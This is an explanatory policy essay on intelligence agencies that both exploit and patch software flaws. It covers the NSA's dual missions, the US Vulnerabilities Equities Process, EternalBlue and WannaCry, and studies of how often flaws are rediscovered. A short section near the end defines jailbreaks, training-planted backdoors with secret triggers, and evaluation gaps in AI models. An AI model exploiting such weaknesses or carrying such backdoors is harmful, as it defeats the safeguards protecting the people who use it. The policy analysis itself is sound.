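# Conflicts of interest when one agency both exploits and secures the same AI vulnerabilities

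## One agency, two missions and the same flaw

In several countries, one intelligence agency both breaks into the computer systems of foreign states and protects those of its own country. Such an agency has a conflict of interest whenever it learns of a flaw in a product that both sides use. The conflict first arose with codes and commercial software, and it now extends to artificial intelligence (AI) models.

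Suppose an agency's engineers find a flaw in a program that runs both in a foreign ministry and in hospitals at home. If the agency reports the flaw, the program's maker fixes it and sends the fix to every customer, including the ministry. The hospitals become safer, but the agency can no longer use the flaw to spy on the ministry. If the agency keeps quiet, it can keep reading the ministry's files, but the hospitals stay open to any criminal or rival state that finds the same flaw or steals the agency's knowledge of it.

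Something close to this happened in May 2017, when a program called WannaCrypt (or WannaCry) spread around the world, locking people out of their data until they paid a ransom. Silicon UK reported that Barts Health, a group of public hospitals in London, had to switch off Wi-Fi networks and cancel appointments. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, wrote in *The need for urgent collective action to keep people safe online* that the means of attack had been stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA). The agency's silence does not explain all of the harm. Microsoft had issued a fix on 14 March, two months before the attack, but it protected only newer Windows systems and computers whose owners had let it install.

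### Flaws, patches and disclosure

A vulnerability is a flaw that lets someone make a system do what its owner did not intend. An exploit is the code or technique that takes advantage of it, and a patch is the maker's repair. A zero-day is a software vulnerability that its maker does not yet know about, so no patch exists. In *Disclosing vs. Hoarding Vulnerabilities*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier (2014) wrote that buyers who want zero-days for attack pay high prices, while makers who want to fix them offer much smaller rewards.

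Disclosure means telling a system's maker about a vulnerability so that the maker can fix it, and usually telling the public later. Retention means keeping the vulnerability secret in order to use it, and stockpiling means retaining many. Equities are the competing government interests in a vulnerability, such as intelligence collection and the safety of domestic users.

Outside government, disclosure has settled customs. In coordinated vulnerability disclosure, the finder tells the maker privately and both keep the details secret until a patch is ready. Microsoft endorses this as "proven industry best practice" in its *January 2020 Security Updates* (2020). Some researchers prefer to publish at once because they think publicity makes companies work faster and lets customers protect themselves. Microsoft (2015) disagreed, arguing that a maker needs time to assess a flaw and design a fix,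 and that early publication puts undue pressure on that work. Many finders compromise by setting a deadline. Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws, gives a maker 90 days. The finders of Meltdown, a flaw in Intel processors, waited longer, holding back the details for about seven months. In the meantime, anyone who can read such a report knows of an unfixed flaw in a product that millions of people use.

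### The NSA's two missions

President Truman created the NSA in 1952, and for years the government did not admit that it existed. Its two missions are signals intelligence, which is spying by intercepting communications and entering foreign computer systems, and information assurance, which is protecting the government's own communications and systems. The second is now called cybersecurity (NSA, 2019). The pairing has wartime roots. According to the NSA's own account of its "dual missions", intercepted signals helped win the Battle of Midway, and a cipher machine called SIGABA kept Allied plans from the enemy.

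For decades a separate directorate ran each mission. FCW's *NSA's Information Assurance Directorate at a crossroads* (2016) described the awkward result, in which one directorate's work included discovering software flaws and the other's included exploiting them. The two have never had equal standing. In *Under the Radar*, a history of the agency's defensive work, Landau (2014) counted fifty pages on signals intelligence and ten on communications security in the NSA portion of David Kahn's *The Codebreakers*. The President's Review Group, which President Obama convened after former NSA contractor Edward Snowden leaked agency documents in 2013, saw a similar imbalance inside bureaucracies. A successful break-in produces new intelligence that senior managers notice, while steady defensive work offers few dramatic successes, so managers who must choose between the missions see the gains from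 break-ins more vividly.

### How shared technology made the missions collide

The NSA seldom had to choose between exploiting a flaw and fixing it when adversaries used different equipment. Techdirt's *Snowden And Schneier Point Out Another Reason Not To Undermine Internet Security* gives Schneier's example of Cold War radios. The NSA could defend the American radios and attack the Soviet ones because they were different. The networks were largely separate too. The Review Group pointed out that when the military found a weakness in its own equipment, it could secretly order its own personnel to deal with it.

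Landau traced how that separation broke down. Until the early 1970s the NSA had the field of communications security to itself. Then IBM designed a strong encryption system, which showed the agency that private companies could do work it had always done alone. The end of the Cold War cut military budgets, and in 1994 Defense Secretary William Perry directed contractors to use commercial products unless only a custom military design would work. New kinds of alliance also weakened the separation. In the Gulf War of 1991 and in Kosovo, American forces fought beside partners they did not fully trust, and they needed secure equipment they could share without revealing how the government's own worked. By 2003 the NSA was approving a public encryption algorithm, designed by two Belgian researchers, for classified American information. Mike Jacobs, a former head of the Information Assurance Directorate,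 told Landau that the agency had once "owned the space" but no longer did.

From then on, protecting the American military meant protecting products that anyone could buy, including the people the NSA spied on. As Schneier (2008) put it in *America's Dilemma*, the agency is supposed to eavesdrop on "their stuff" and protect "our stuff", and both sides now use the same stuff. The NSA called this the "equities issue". Its defensive mission formally covers "national security systems", chiefly military and intelligence ones, and not every computer in the country. But when a hospital and an army base run the same version of Windows, the same patch fixes both.

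The Review Group also noted that civilian computer owners are outside any military chain of command, so warnings and patches must reach many of them publicly, where adversaries can read them too. Defenders can no longer fix their own systems secretly while leaving their adversaries' systems vulnerable. The group concluded that the two functions therefore "conflict more fundamentally than before". The strength of the conflict still depends on the flaw. If only one foreign army uses the affected equipment, the flaw doesn't endanger domestic users, and an agency can exploit it in good conscience.

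By Schneier's account, the NSA tended to keep vulnerabilities to itself in the 1980s, grew more helpful in the 1990s, hoarded them again after the attacks of September 2001, and was slowly reversing course by 2008. In Landau's account, however, one part of the agency helped give the public strong encryption through the 2000s while another built tools to get past the firewalls and operating systems of nearly every major manufacturer. She did not think the public help was a decoy. The agency used the intrusion tools against selected targets, as far as the leaked documents showed, whereas the protections reached everybody.

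There is a case for sometimes keeping a flaw secret. In the White House's *Heartbleed* (2014), Michael Daniel, then the president's cybersecurity coordinator, wrote that disclosure can mean giving up intelligence that might stop a terrorist attack, prevent the theft of intellectual property, or reveal more dangerous flaws that hackers are already using. He also held that disclosure is right in most cases, and that a huge stockpile of undisclosed flaws would not serve the country. Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard law professor writing in Lawfare, complained that critics such as Schneier assumed, without argument, that network security always outweighs other values. He also raised the possibility that an agency that does both jobs understands the trade-off better than one that does only one. The Review Group accepted that experts learn from both breaking in and keeping others out, but thought they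 could still share what they learn from separate organisations.

### Three forms of the conflict

The hospital case is an example of withholding, the simplest form of the conflict, in which the agency finds a flaw that somebody else made by accident and says nothing. The result can lean towards secrecy even if everyone acts in good faith because, as the Review Group observed, people who have found a way into a system may be reluctant to see it patched. The United States uses an interagency procedure, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process, to decide whether to disclose a flaw, so that the agency does not decide alone.

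An agency that helps to write a security standard can also deliberately weaken it. The NSA had this opportunity because the civilian body that sets American encryption standards, now the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), had limited knowledge of cryptography and relied on the NSA for technical help. Documents leaked by Snowden and quoted by Landau describe a signals intelligence project with money to "insert vulnerabilities into commercial encryption systems" and to influence standards. The best-known result is Dual_EC_DRBG, a method of generating random numbers that NIST recommended and that almost certainly contained a backdoor, a hidden way in for whoever holds a secret. Unlike withholding a flaw that already exists, weakening a standard makes every product that follows it less secure.

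In the remaining form, an agency uses information it was given for defence to carry out attacks. China is the clearest example. Since September 2021, companies doing business there have had to report software vulnerabilities to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology within 48 hours of discovery, usually before any patch exists. According to *Sleight of hand* (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023), the ministry shares these reports with the national computer emergency team, whose own database is open to partner organisations, including a regional office of the Ministry of State Security, China's main civilian intelligence service. The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022), told Congress that this service exploits vulnerabilities submitted to the government. The evidence that the new rule made a difference is weaker. Microsoft saw Chinese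 groups using more zero-days after it took effect and called the rule a likely cause, but Cary and Del Rosso caution that less than a year of data is too little to establish a trend.

Similar suspicions have arisen in the West, on weaker evidence. In 2013 Bloomberg reported, according to The Next Web, that Microsoft told US agencies about flaws before it released the patches, and that the agencies could use the warnings both to protect government computers and to break into those of terrorists or military foes. The sources were anonymous and described a possible use, not a particular operation. Microsoft replied, according to GeekWire, that early notice gives the government a head start on managing risk, but the same notice could serve both purposes.

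Since 11 September 2026, EU law has required manufacturers to report any vulnerability in their products within 24 hours of learning that a malicious actor is exploiting it, according to *How to Report Incidents and Actively Exploited Vulnerabilities* (2026) by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The reports go to ENISA and to national computer security teams. While the law was still a draft, a group of security experts objected in the R Street Institute's *Coalition Letter Urging Reconsideration of the Vulnerability Disclosure Requirements* (2023). They warned that dozens of government bodies would hold a running list of unpatched flaws, and that nothing in the draft stopped those bodies from using it for intelligence. They asked for an explicit ban on that use.

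### What the conflict costs in trust

In the United States, most reporting of flaws is voluntary, so an agency that wants to hear about them depends on goodwill. Withholding flaws erodes that goodwill because the exchange looks one-sided. The company tells the agency what it knows, while the agency may be keeping quiet about a flaw in the company's own product. GeekWire (2017) reported that after WannaCrypt, Smith attacked the "stockpiling of vulnerabilities" and demanded that agencies disclose them. Weakening a standard makes the agency's advice suspect. An engineer who cannot tell an honest recommendation from a sabotaged one without redoing the analysis has reason to doubt both. Landau judged that by helping with such an effort, the NSA's defensive side had risked the public trust it had spent years earning. Using defensive reports for attacks undermines reporting, since a company that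 reports a flaw may be helping someone attack its own customers. The experts who wrote to the EU predicted, without measurements, that some researchers would stop reporting and some manufacturers would become less willing to listen.

By late 2013, the experts whom the Review Group consulted doubted that the NSA was committed to defence at all. Distrust has not always kept companies from seeking the agency's help. When Google discovered intruders in its systems, it accepted the criticism and turned to the NSA, because no other part of the government had the skill. The agency has also tried to regain trust. In January 2020 it told Microsoft about a serious flaw in the part of Windows that handles cryptography and, for the first time, let the company publicly credit it with the discovery, CyberScoop reported. Anne Neuberger, who led the NSA's new Cybersecurity Directorate, told MIT Technology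 Review that the aim was to build trust with the security community. The NSA gave up a flaw it could have used, but Microsoft could not know what else the agency had found and kept.

### Weaknesses in AI models

The same choice now arises with AI models, which have different kinds of flaws. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards are meant to prevent. A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone plants in a model through its training and that a secret trigger activates. An evaluation gap is a dangerous ability or behaviour that a model's tests miss. Here, "AI model weakness" means any of the three. A foreign ministry and a hospital can use the same model, just as they can use the same operating system, so when an agency finds a weakness in it, keeping the weakness secret helps one of its missions and reporting it helps the other. However, a developer often cannot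 fix a model as cleanly as it can patch a program.

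## How the United States decides whether to disclose a software flaw

Since 2010 the US government has had written rules, known as the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), for deciding whether to disclose a software flaw or keep it secret. They apply to every federal agency that learns of a flaw, including intelligence, law enforcement and network defence agencies. The government kept the rules themselves secret for years. In November 2017, six months after WannaCry, the White House published a 14-page charter. *Post-WannaCry, White House Clarifies Approach to Vulnerability Disclosure* (Henderson, 2017) presented the charter as a move towards openness.

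### From discovery to decision

A flaw must go through the process if it is both newly discovered and not publicly known. "Newly discovered" means that the government learned of it after 16 February 2010, when the first version of the rules took effect. A flaw is publicly known once the product's maker is aware of it or anyone can find it described in public. In practice, the process deals with zero-days. The charter excludes badly configured equipment, the misuse of a device's intended features, and products designed without security.

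The agency that found the flaw sends a description of it, a list of the affected products and a recommendation to the executive secretariat, an office in the NSA. The secretariat has one business day to alert the other agencies. They have five business days to say whether they have a stake in the flaw and whether they agree with the recommendation. If one objects, the agencies concerned have another seven business days to reach agreement. If they don't, the dispute goes to the Equities Review Board.

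Ten departments and offices sit on the board: Defense, Homeland Security, Justice, State, Treasury, Commerce, Energy, the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) and the White House budget office. The NSA takes part through the Defense Department, and the charter provides for both its signals intelligence staff and its information assurance staff to attend. The board meets monthly, or sooner if a case is urgent. It seeks consensus and votes if it cannot reach one. An agency with a stake in the flaw can contest the result before the National Security Council, the president's forum for settling disputes between departments.

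The board also has options between full disclosure and full secrecy. It can tell selected organisations how to protect themselves without describing the flaw, warn American and allied agencies through classified channels, or limit how the government may use the flaw. It can also tell the maker about the flaw by "indirect means", a phrase the charter does not explain.

If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency that found it normally has seven business days to tell the maker, and is then supposed to check whether the maker's response is adequate. If the board decides to retain the flaw, it reviews that decision every year until someone discloses or fixes the flaw. If evidence emerges that criminals or a foreign state are already exploiting a retained flaw, the members have one business day to reconsider, according to *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023,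 Per First-Ever Report*, an article in the cybersecurity newsletter Zero Day.

The NSA has several roles in the same case. It may have found the flaw, it may want to use it, and its defensive staff may want it fixed. It also houses the secretariat, which circulates the papers and keeps the records. When another agency finds a flaw in equipment or cryptography that the NSA has certified, that agency must pass it to the NSA, which takes over the case and submits it. An official at the National Security Council directs the process, and the secretariat has no vote. But the secretariat handles every submission and writes the annual report, which gives it some influence over what the other members see. Some reformers want to move it out of the NSA.

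### What the board weighs

The charter has an annex of considerations for the board. In plain words, they are these:

- For defence, the board considers how widely people use the product and how much they rely on it, what an attacker would need in order to exploit the flaw, how much damage would follow, and how likely it is that others will find the flaw or get hold of it. It also considers whether users can protect themselves without a patch, whether the maker is likely to produce one, and how many users would install it.
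- For intelligence, policing and military operations, it considers what the flaw has yielded or could yield, whether it works against important targets, whether the government could get the same information another way, and whether disclosure would expose a secret source or method.
- For commerce, it considers the damage to the government's relations with industry if the government's knowledge of the flaw came out.
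- For foreign relations, it considers the same damage to relations with other countries.

The government can have defensive reasons not to disclose a flaw. Attackers compare patched software with the old version to find what the maker changed, then attack computers that have not been updated. If the software runs in old factory equipment that nobody will ever update, a patch may help attackers more than users.

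The annex has no scores or weights, so two boards could apply it in good faith to the same flaw and disagree. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who once worked on strategy at Microsoft, told Zero Day that no reliable formula exists for judging the risk. She said even Microsoft finds it hard, because it may know how many direct customers use a piece of code but not how many other companies have built the code into medical devices or cash machines. The government knows less than Microsoft about Microsoft's customers, and it has to make the same estimate for every other maker's products.

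By contrast, an agency that is already using a flaw can point to the reports it has produced. The charter lets agencies bring in experts to support their positions, but a Commerce or Treasury official can seldom check how much intelligence would be lost. The President's Review Group noticed a similar imbalance inside agencies.

### Flaws that escape the review

Some flaws never reach a vote because the charter makes exceptions for sensitive operations and for agreements with partners. The details of both exceptions are in a classified annex. The partners may be foreign governments that share a flaw under a memorandum of understanding, or companies that sell one under a non-disclosure agreement. Zero Day explains that a seller would want such an agreement because it plans to sell the same flaw to other customers, and a patch would destroy the flaw's value.

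This is the largest known gap in the process. When a broker sells a flaw to several buyers, several parties know about it, which should strengthen the case for disclosure. Yet the agreement that makes those repeat sales possible also keeps the flaw from the board. The exception gives an agency that wants to keep the option of using a flaw a reason to buy one instead of looking for one itself, although no public evidence shows how often agencies act on that incentive. The argument for the exception is that if every purchase led to disclosure, many sellers would sell only to other governments, so the flaws would stay unpatched and American agencies would not know about them.

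A 2016 case showed another way an agency can bypass the review. The FBI paid an outside party to unlock an iPhone that had belonged to one of the attackers in a mass shooting in San Bernardino, California. It then announced that it could not submit the method to the VEP because it had bought the use of the tool without the rights to its technical details. Without those details, the FBI could not describe the flaw to the board.

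Each agency must keep a list of the flaws it has excepted and report them to the board's chair. All the board's members learn how many there are, and Congress's intelligence committees also receive a count, but the public does not.

### How the rules became public

The process grew out of a working group that met in 2008. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, later obtained some of its papers, with little left unredacted. According to EFF (2015), they show that the group recognised the separate concerns of "Offense" and "Defense" and asked officials to write scenarios illustrating the choices. The group's work led to the 2010 policy, which set up the secretariat in the NSA.

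For the first three years, agencies largely failed to follow the disclosure process. Michael Daniel, the former White House coordinator, told Zero Day that the NSA reviewed its own flaws internally but that the cases did not reach the National Security Council. The NSA, which had an interest in exploiting the flaws, was therefore deciding cases that the rules had assigned to a group of agencies. In December 2013 the President's Review Group recommended that the government have most zero-days patched quickly and keep one secret only rarely, for a short time and after senior officials from several agencies had approved it.

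The policy became public because of a bug called Heartbleed. In April 2014 researchers announced that OpenSSL, free software that many websites used to encrypt traffic, had contained the bug since 2012. The bug let an outsider read fragments of a server's memory, which could hold passwords and secret keys. Bloomberg News reported that the NSA had known about it for at least two years and had exploited it. ODNI denied this and revealed that a review process existed, to show that the government would have disclosed such a flaw. No evidence for Bloomberg's report has come out since.

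Later that month, Daniel's post on Heartbleed for the White House listed what he wanted to know when an agency proposed to keep a flaw secret. Much of the list reappears in the charter's annex, including how widely people use the system and how likely someone else is to find the flaw. He also wanted to know how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it would notice if somebody else was exploiting the flaw, and whether the agency could use the flaw briefly and then disclose it. The last question matters because the statistics the government published later count a flaw as disclosed even if an agency exploited it for a year before reporting it.

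The post described principles but did not include the policy. EFF requested the documents in May 2014 and sued the NSA and ODNI in July. None of the first documents it received seemed to be newer than 2010, although the White House had claimed in spring 2014 to have "re-invigorated" the process. EFF compared the process to "vaporware", software that a company advertises but never delivers. The government had also blacked out every mention of "offensive" uses of vulnerabilities, according to *EFF FOIA Filings Surface More Info on Zero Days*, an EFF post that the legal research blog beSpacific republished. A later version restored a passage acknowledging that a flaw in commercial technology can create competing interests for the offensive and defensive missions. EFF obtained a largely complete copy of the policy in January 2016. That March, after reading the entire policy in private, the judge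 let the government keep the remaining redactions, according to the Justice Department's *Elec. Frontier Found. v. NSA* (2016).

In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools stolen from the NSA. The first batch included working attacks on firewalls (devices that filter traffic into a network) made by companies such as Cisco. Some of the files were about three years old, and Cisco had to rush out a fix for a flaw it had not known about. The leak gave critics actual examples of flaws the government had retained, which they had lacked before. Dark Reading's *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities* (2017) named the leak as a main reason for the demands for openness that led to the 2017 charter. The Washington Times (2017) also pointed to the large attacks that had used the stolen tools.

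### EternalBlue as a test of the process

The most damaging of those tools, EternalBlue, exploited a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers on a network share files and printers. It let an attacker run code on another machine without needing a password or a click from the user, so a program carrying it could copy itself from computer to computer.

The NSA has never publicly confirmed that EternalBlue was its tool. The fullest account comes from former officials, who told The Washington Post in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years and collected an extraordinary amount of intelligence. One compared using it to fishing with dynamite. Staff had discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to report to Microsoft, and had decided to keep it secret. The agency told Microsoft after learning that the tool had been stolen, but neither has published the date of that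 warning. Microsoft cancelled its monthly security release in February 2017, which was unusual, and issued the patch on 14 March. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

WannaCry appeared on 12 May and spread using EternalBlue. According to Europol, the EU's police agency, it reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's National Audit Office later found that it had disrupted about a third of England's hospital trusts. A security researcher slowed it within hours by registering a web address that the program checked before locking a computer. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

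NotPetya followed on 27 June. Attackers whom the same governments identified as Russian military officers planted it in an update to a Ukrainian accounting program. It looked like ransomware, but victims had no real way of recovering their files. It spread from Ukraine to the shipping company Maersk, the drug maker Merck and many others, and the White House put the total damage at about $10 billion. EternalBlue was one of several ways it spread. NotPetya also collected passwords from infected computers and used them to log in to others, including ones that had installed Microsoft's patch. Earlier disclosure would therefore have reduced the damage without preventing the attack.

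The charter's criteria give strong reasons both to disclose the flaw behind EternalBlue and to keep it secret. The flaw was in almost every version of Windows, businesses and hospitals relied on the software, and an attack could spread by itself. But if the former officials were right, few flaws had ever been so valuable to American intelligence. The case for retention also depended on the flaw staying secret, and that case failed because somebody stole the tool. How likely others were to find the flaw by themselves hardly mattered in the end. The charter does direct the board to consider whether attackers might "acquire" knowledge of a flaw, which can cover theft. But an agency asked to estimate the risk of theft has to judge its own security, and it is unlikely to tell the other members that its security is weak.

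It is harder to say whether the VEP failed. If the agency had been using EternalBlue for five years, it found the flaw before 2014, at a time when nobody outside the NSA reliably reviewed such cases. The revived process could have reviewed the flaw later, but the government has not said whether it did. In the agency's defense, its warning reached Microsoft in time for a patch to come out a month before the leak, which protected many computers. But if the NSA had disclosed the flaw when it found it, owners would have had years to update before anyone published the tool.

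### What the government's numbers show

Officials have answered the charge of hoarding mainly by citing the share of vulnerabilities they disclose. In 2015 the NSA said it had disclosed more than 91 per cent of the vulnerabilities that had gone through its internal review and were in products made or used in the United States. It said the rest included some that makers had fixed before it could tell them. The government has since cited a figure of more than 90 per cent for the VEP.

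The first actual count came out in January 2025, when Senator Ron Wyden, an Oregon Democrat on the intelligence committee, published a single page from ODNI. According to ODNI's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*, the government disclosed 39 vulnerabilities to makers or the public through the process in fiscal year 2023 (October 2022 to September 2023). Twenty-nine were new submissions. The board had considered the other ten in earlier years and kept them secret.

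The page does not give the number of flaws the board reviewed or retained, so nobody can use it to check the 90 per cent claim. Its count of 29 new disclosures is consistent with the board keeping about three of that year's new cases, which would be a 90 per cent disclosure rate, or keeping 29, which would be 50 per cent.

A full set of percentages would still leave out a good deal. Flaws that agencies excepted under partner agreements or for sensitive operations were never up for decision, so they do not lower the disclosure rate. Each flaw counts once, whether it affects an obscure program or every Windows computer, so an agency could disclose nine minor flaws out of ten and keep the one that mattered most. The percentages also don't show how long an agency used a flaw before disclosing it. For the ten older cases, ODNI gave neither the length of the delay nor the reason it ended. The board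 may have learned that someone else was exploiting the flaws, or the agencies may have had no further use for them. Moussouris inferred that in each earlier review the board must have decided that the risk had not grown enough to stop using them. The ten cases are evidence that the yearly review sometimes changes the outcome, and also that flaws the government eventually judged safe to disclose had gone unpatched for at least one review cycle.

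Congress had also asked how many of the disclosed flaws the software makers had patched. ODNI replied that the number is unknown because the intelligence agencies do not collect it. Yet under the charter, the disclosing agency is supposed to follow up with the maker. Disclosure protects people only if a patch follows, so the government cannot show how much safety it gained by giving up the 39 flaws.

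The size of the stockpile is also secret. Jason Healey, a Columbia University scholar and former government cybersecurity strategist, estimated in 2016 that the government held dozens of zero-days, not the hundreds or thousands many people imagined. He based this on official statements and leaked budgets, and nobody outside the government can confirm it.

### Is the process weighted towards offence?

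Critics have distrusted the process from the start. After Heartbleed, Just Security, a law and policy forum, published an argument that the public could reasonably believe the NSA was more likely to expose people to online threats than to protect them. When the 2010 policy came out, civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies took part in the decisions and that nobody represented the public. The location of the secretariat and the exceptions for purchased flaws add to the distrust.

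The board's membership gives less support to the charge. Commerce, Treasury, Energy and Homeland Security all have reasons to want flaws fixed, and the agencies that spy or investigate do not hold a majority of the ten seats. But some members have interests on both sides. Homeland Security protects civilian networks and also contains the Secret Service, which investigates crimes, and the Defense Department includes the NSA, which both exploits flaws and defends against them. A Wyden aide told Zero Day that the public does not know how often the offensive agencies outvote the defensive ones, how many decisions are unanimous or how many follow an appeal. Those numbers would be a much better test of the charge than a disclosure rate, and the government could publish them without describing any flaws.

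The government's reply to critics rests partly on the wording of the current charter, which gives priority to the public's interest in security unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. The 2010 version emphasised the government's interests. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator in 2017, also defended keeping some flaws secret. In a statement reprinted with the charter in *Document* (Sauter, 2017), Joyce argued that exploits help the government identify attackers and gather evidence of crimes, and that adversaries would not give up their own exploits if the United States did. Joyce had earlier led the NSA's hacking unit, so he knew the value of retained flaws from experience, but his career also illustrates why critics wanted somebody from outside on the board.

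Others think the process leans too far towards defence. Dave Aitel, a former NSA computer scientist, and Matt Tait, who had worked for Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued this in Lawfare in 2016. They warned that an adversary who learns of a disclosed flaw can search old records for signs of its use and uncover past American operations. They also doubted that removing one flaw makes much difference to a large program that contains many more. Their second point is strong for software full of similar bugs, but it is weak for a case like EternalBlue, because a single patch stopped WannaCry on every computer where it was installed.

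Public evidence makes it plausible that the government discloses most of the flaws it reviews. That does not show that it puts defence first, because the flaws it does not review may be the most valuable ones.

### Policy without a statute

Five days after WannaCry, a bipartisan group in Congress introduced the Protecting Our Ability to Counter Hacking (PATCH) Act. The bill would have written a review board into law and required regular reports to Congress. The Secretary of Homeland Security would have chaired the board, giving the leading role to a civilian department charged with protecting networks. The NSA, CIA, FBI, Commerce Department and Director of National Intelligence would have had permanent seats, and other departments would have joined when a case concerned them. Supporters wanted rules that a president could not quietly drop. The charter published six months later met part of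 the demand for openness, and the bill never passed.

In the defence authorisation act for 2020, Congress required ODNI to give the intelligence committees a classified report each year, with a public appendix. The report must state how many flaws were submitted for review, how many were excluded from it and how many were disclosed. The appendices should go back to 2018, but when Zero Day wrote about the 2023 appendix in early 2025, it was the only one ODNI had released.

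The rest of the process is policy, so a president can change it without a vote. The administration must tell the intelligence committees about a change, but it need not tell the public. Healey told Zero Day that the disclosure rate was one of the few places where a White House could "set the dial" between defence and offence, and that he could imagine the second Trump administration making secrecy the default. There is no public sign that it has done so. The 2017 charter remains the latest published version, and *After the Flood* (Healey and Daniel, 2026) still treated the process as current when it called for changes in September 2026. An unpublished revision is possible. In March 2026, Wyden (2026) complained in *Wyden Calls on Senate to Reform Mass Surveillance, Protect Americans' Rights* that Joshua Rudd, then the nominee to lead the NSA, would not rule out secretly breaking the agency's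 public policies. His complaint was about the agency's rules in general, but it applies to rules like the VEP.

A newer programme may affect the process even if the charter stays the same. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury to work with the NSA, the Department of Homeland Security and the National Cyber Director to set up a clearinghouse for software flaws that AI models find. The White House launched it in July as Gold Eagle. According to *White House Launches Gold Eagle Initiative for Cybersecurity Vulnerability Coordination* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, the programme is meant to find flaws and get them fixed, and has already begun to take in reports from industry. Mayer Brown also notes that the announcement left several questions open, including whether the programme will share all its findings in the same way and how long only participants will have access to them.

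Under the charter's definitions, whether the board reviews a flaw can depend on whom an AI company tells first. If the company tells the software's maker first, the flaw counts as publicly known and the board has nothing to decide. If it tells the clearinghouse first, the government may hold a zero-day that the maker has not heard of, and the NSA may be among those who know. The charter would then seem to require the government to submit the flaw to the board, unless the terms on which the company shared it count as a partner agreement, in which case the board would not review it.

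## How likely others are to find a flaw kept secret

An agency that keeps a flaw secret is betting that nobody else will find it while it still matters. People at the NSA call a flaw NOBUS ("nobody but us") when they judge that only their own side can exploit it. Michael Hayden, a former NSA director, gave the example of an encryption weakness that takes "four acres of Cray computers" (supercomputers) to exploit. He argued that if nobody else could do that, the agency had no legal or ethical duty to get the weakness fixed and could use it to keep Americans safe.

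### The advantages behind NOBUS

Hayden's example depends on computing power, but access can also give an agency an advantage. A flaw that works only for someone who can already intercept traffic is of little use to a criminal gang. American agencies are better placed to use it, because much of the world's internet traffic crosses cables in the United States or allied countries, and American law can compel American companies to hand over data. Skill can also be an advantage, since an agency with good mathematicians and engineers may find flaws that others overlook, or combine several minor ones into a working attack. An agency may also have secret knowledge. If it planted a backdoor, it may hold a key that others would need to use it, even if they knew the backdoor was there.

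Some of these advantages last longer than others. Access lasts as long as the cable routes and the laws don't change, and a secret key gives an advantage until someone steals it. Advantages in computing power and skill shrink as computing gets cheaper and rivals hire and train people. Some flaws can be exploited without any of these advantages. EternalBlue required no supercomputer or special position on the network, so criminals could use it within weeks of the leak. A flaw that an agency buys from a broker is not NOBUS either, because the seller also knows about it.

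The case for keeping an ordinary software bug secret depends mainly on the chance of rediscovery, which is when someone else independently finds the same bug. Rediscovery can happen quickly, as when two teams found Heartbleed within days of each other.

### Two attempts to measure rediscovery

Until 2017 there was little evidence on how often others find a flaw that has been kept secret, and published estimates ranged from 1 to 9 per cent. Two studies that year tried to improve on those estimates.

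Ablon and Bogart (2017), in the RAND Corporation report *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, used records from 2002 to 2016 of 207 zero-day exploits, obtained from a private group that develops them. They checked whether anyone else had since made each underlying flaw public, for instance in a security notice or on a mailing list. They then treated the collection as a stockpile whose owner checks it at regular intervals and discards exploits for flaws that have become public. With yearly checks, the median share discarded was 5.76 per cent (usually quoted as 5.7). With checks every 90 days, it was 0.87 per cent. When nothing was discarded over the whole 14 years, about 40 per cent of the flaws had become public.

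They also estimated lifespans for 127 of the exploits, using the methods medical researchers use to estimate patients' survival, and found an average of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws became public within about a year and a half, while another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. None of the features they tested, such as the operating system affected or whether the code was open, had a statistically significant link to how long a flaw lasted. A larger sample might have revealed one, but on this evidence a review board cannot tell in advance which flaws are likely to stay secret.

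The group had bought nine of its exploits from outsiders. Seven of those became public, after just under a year and a half on average. Nine is a small sample, but bought flaws are the ones that partner agreements can keep out of the VEP.

*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) covers 2,679 flaws reported to software makers, nearly all of high or critical severity, in OpenSSL, Android and the browsers Chrome and Firefox. It counts a flaw as rediscovered if at least two different parties reported it. In the July version, the rediscovery rate within a year was 15 to 20 per cent for Android and the two browsers, according to The Hill's report at the time, *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought*.

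Herr and colleagues revised that figure after review because some of the "duplicates" in Chrome's records turned out to be automatic reports from Google's own testing software, or repeat reports from one person. In October they published a new overall rate of 12.7 per cent, with 10.8 per cent for Chrome, 14 for Firefox and 21.9 for Android. They also withdrew their July suggestion that flaws the US government kept secret might, once rediscovered, account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. That estimate depended on an outside guess at the size of the NSA's stockpile, and they concluded that too little is known about what such a stockpile contains.

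### Why the two studies disagree

RAND's flaws came from professionals who wanted working tools, while those in the other study came from popular products whose makers pay rewards for reports, so many people were searching the same code. Severity may also matter. Bugcrowd, a company that runs reward programmes, told Herr and colleagues that its most severe flaws had a rediscovery rate of 16.9 per cent, against 28.1 per cent for the next tier down. This gives some support to agencies that think their best flaws are less likely than average to be found by others.

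The studies also counted different events. RAND's researchers could see a rediscovery only if the flaw became public. An agency should worry most about a foreign intelligence service finding the same flaw and also keeping it secret, which would have left no trace in the data. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* made a similar objection in 2017, that critics of retention are not quite asking how often flaws become public. Herr and colleagues counted any second reporter, including the maker's own staff, but they could watch only until a patch came out, so a flaw fixed in a week had little time to be found again. Their records also had gaps. Heartbleed isn't among their duplicates because OpenSSL credited only one of the two teams that found it.

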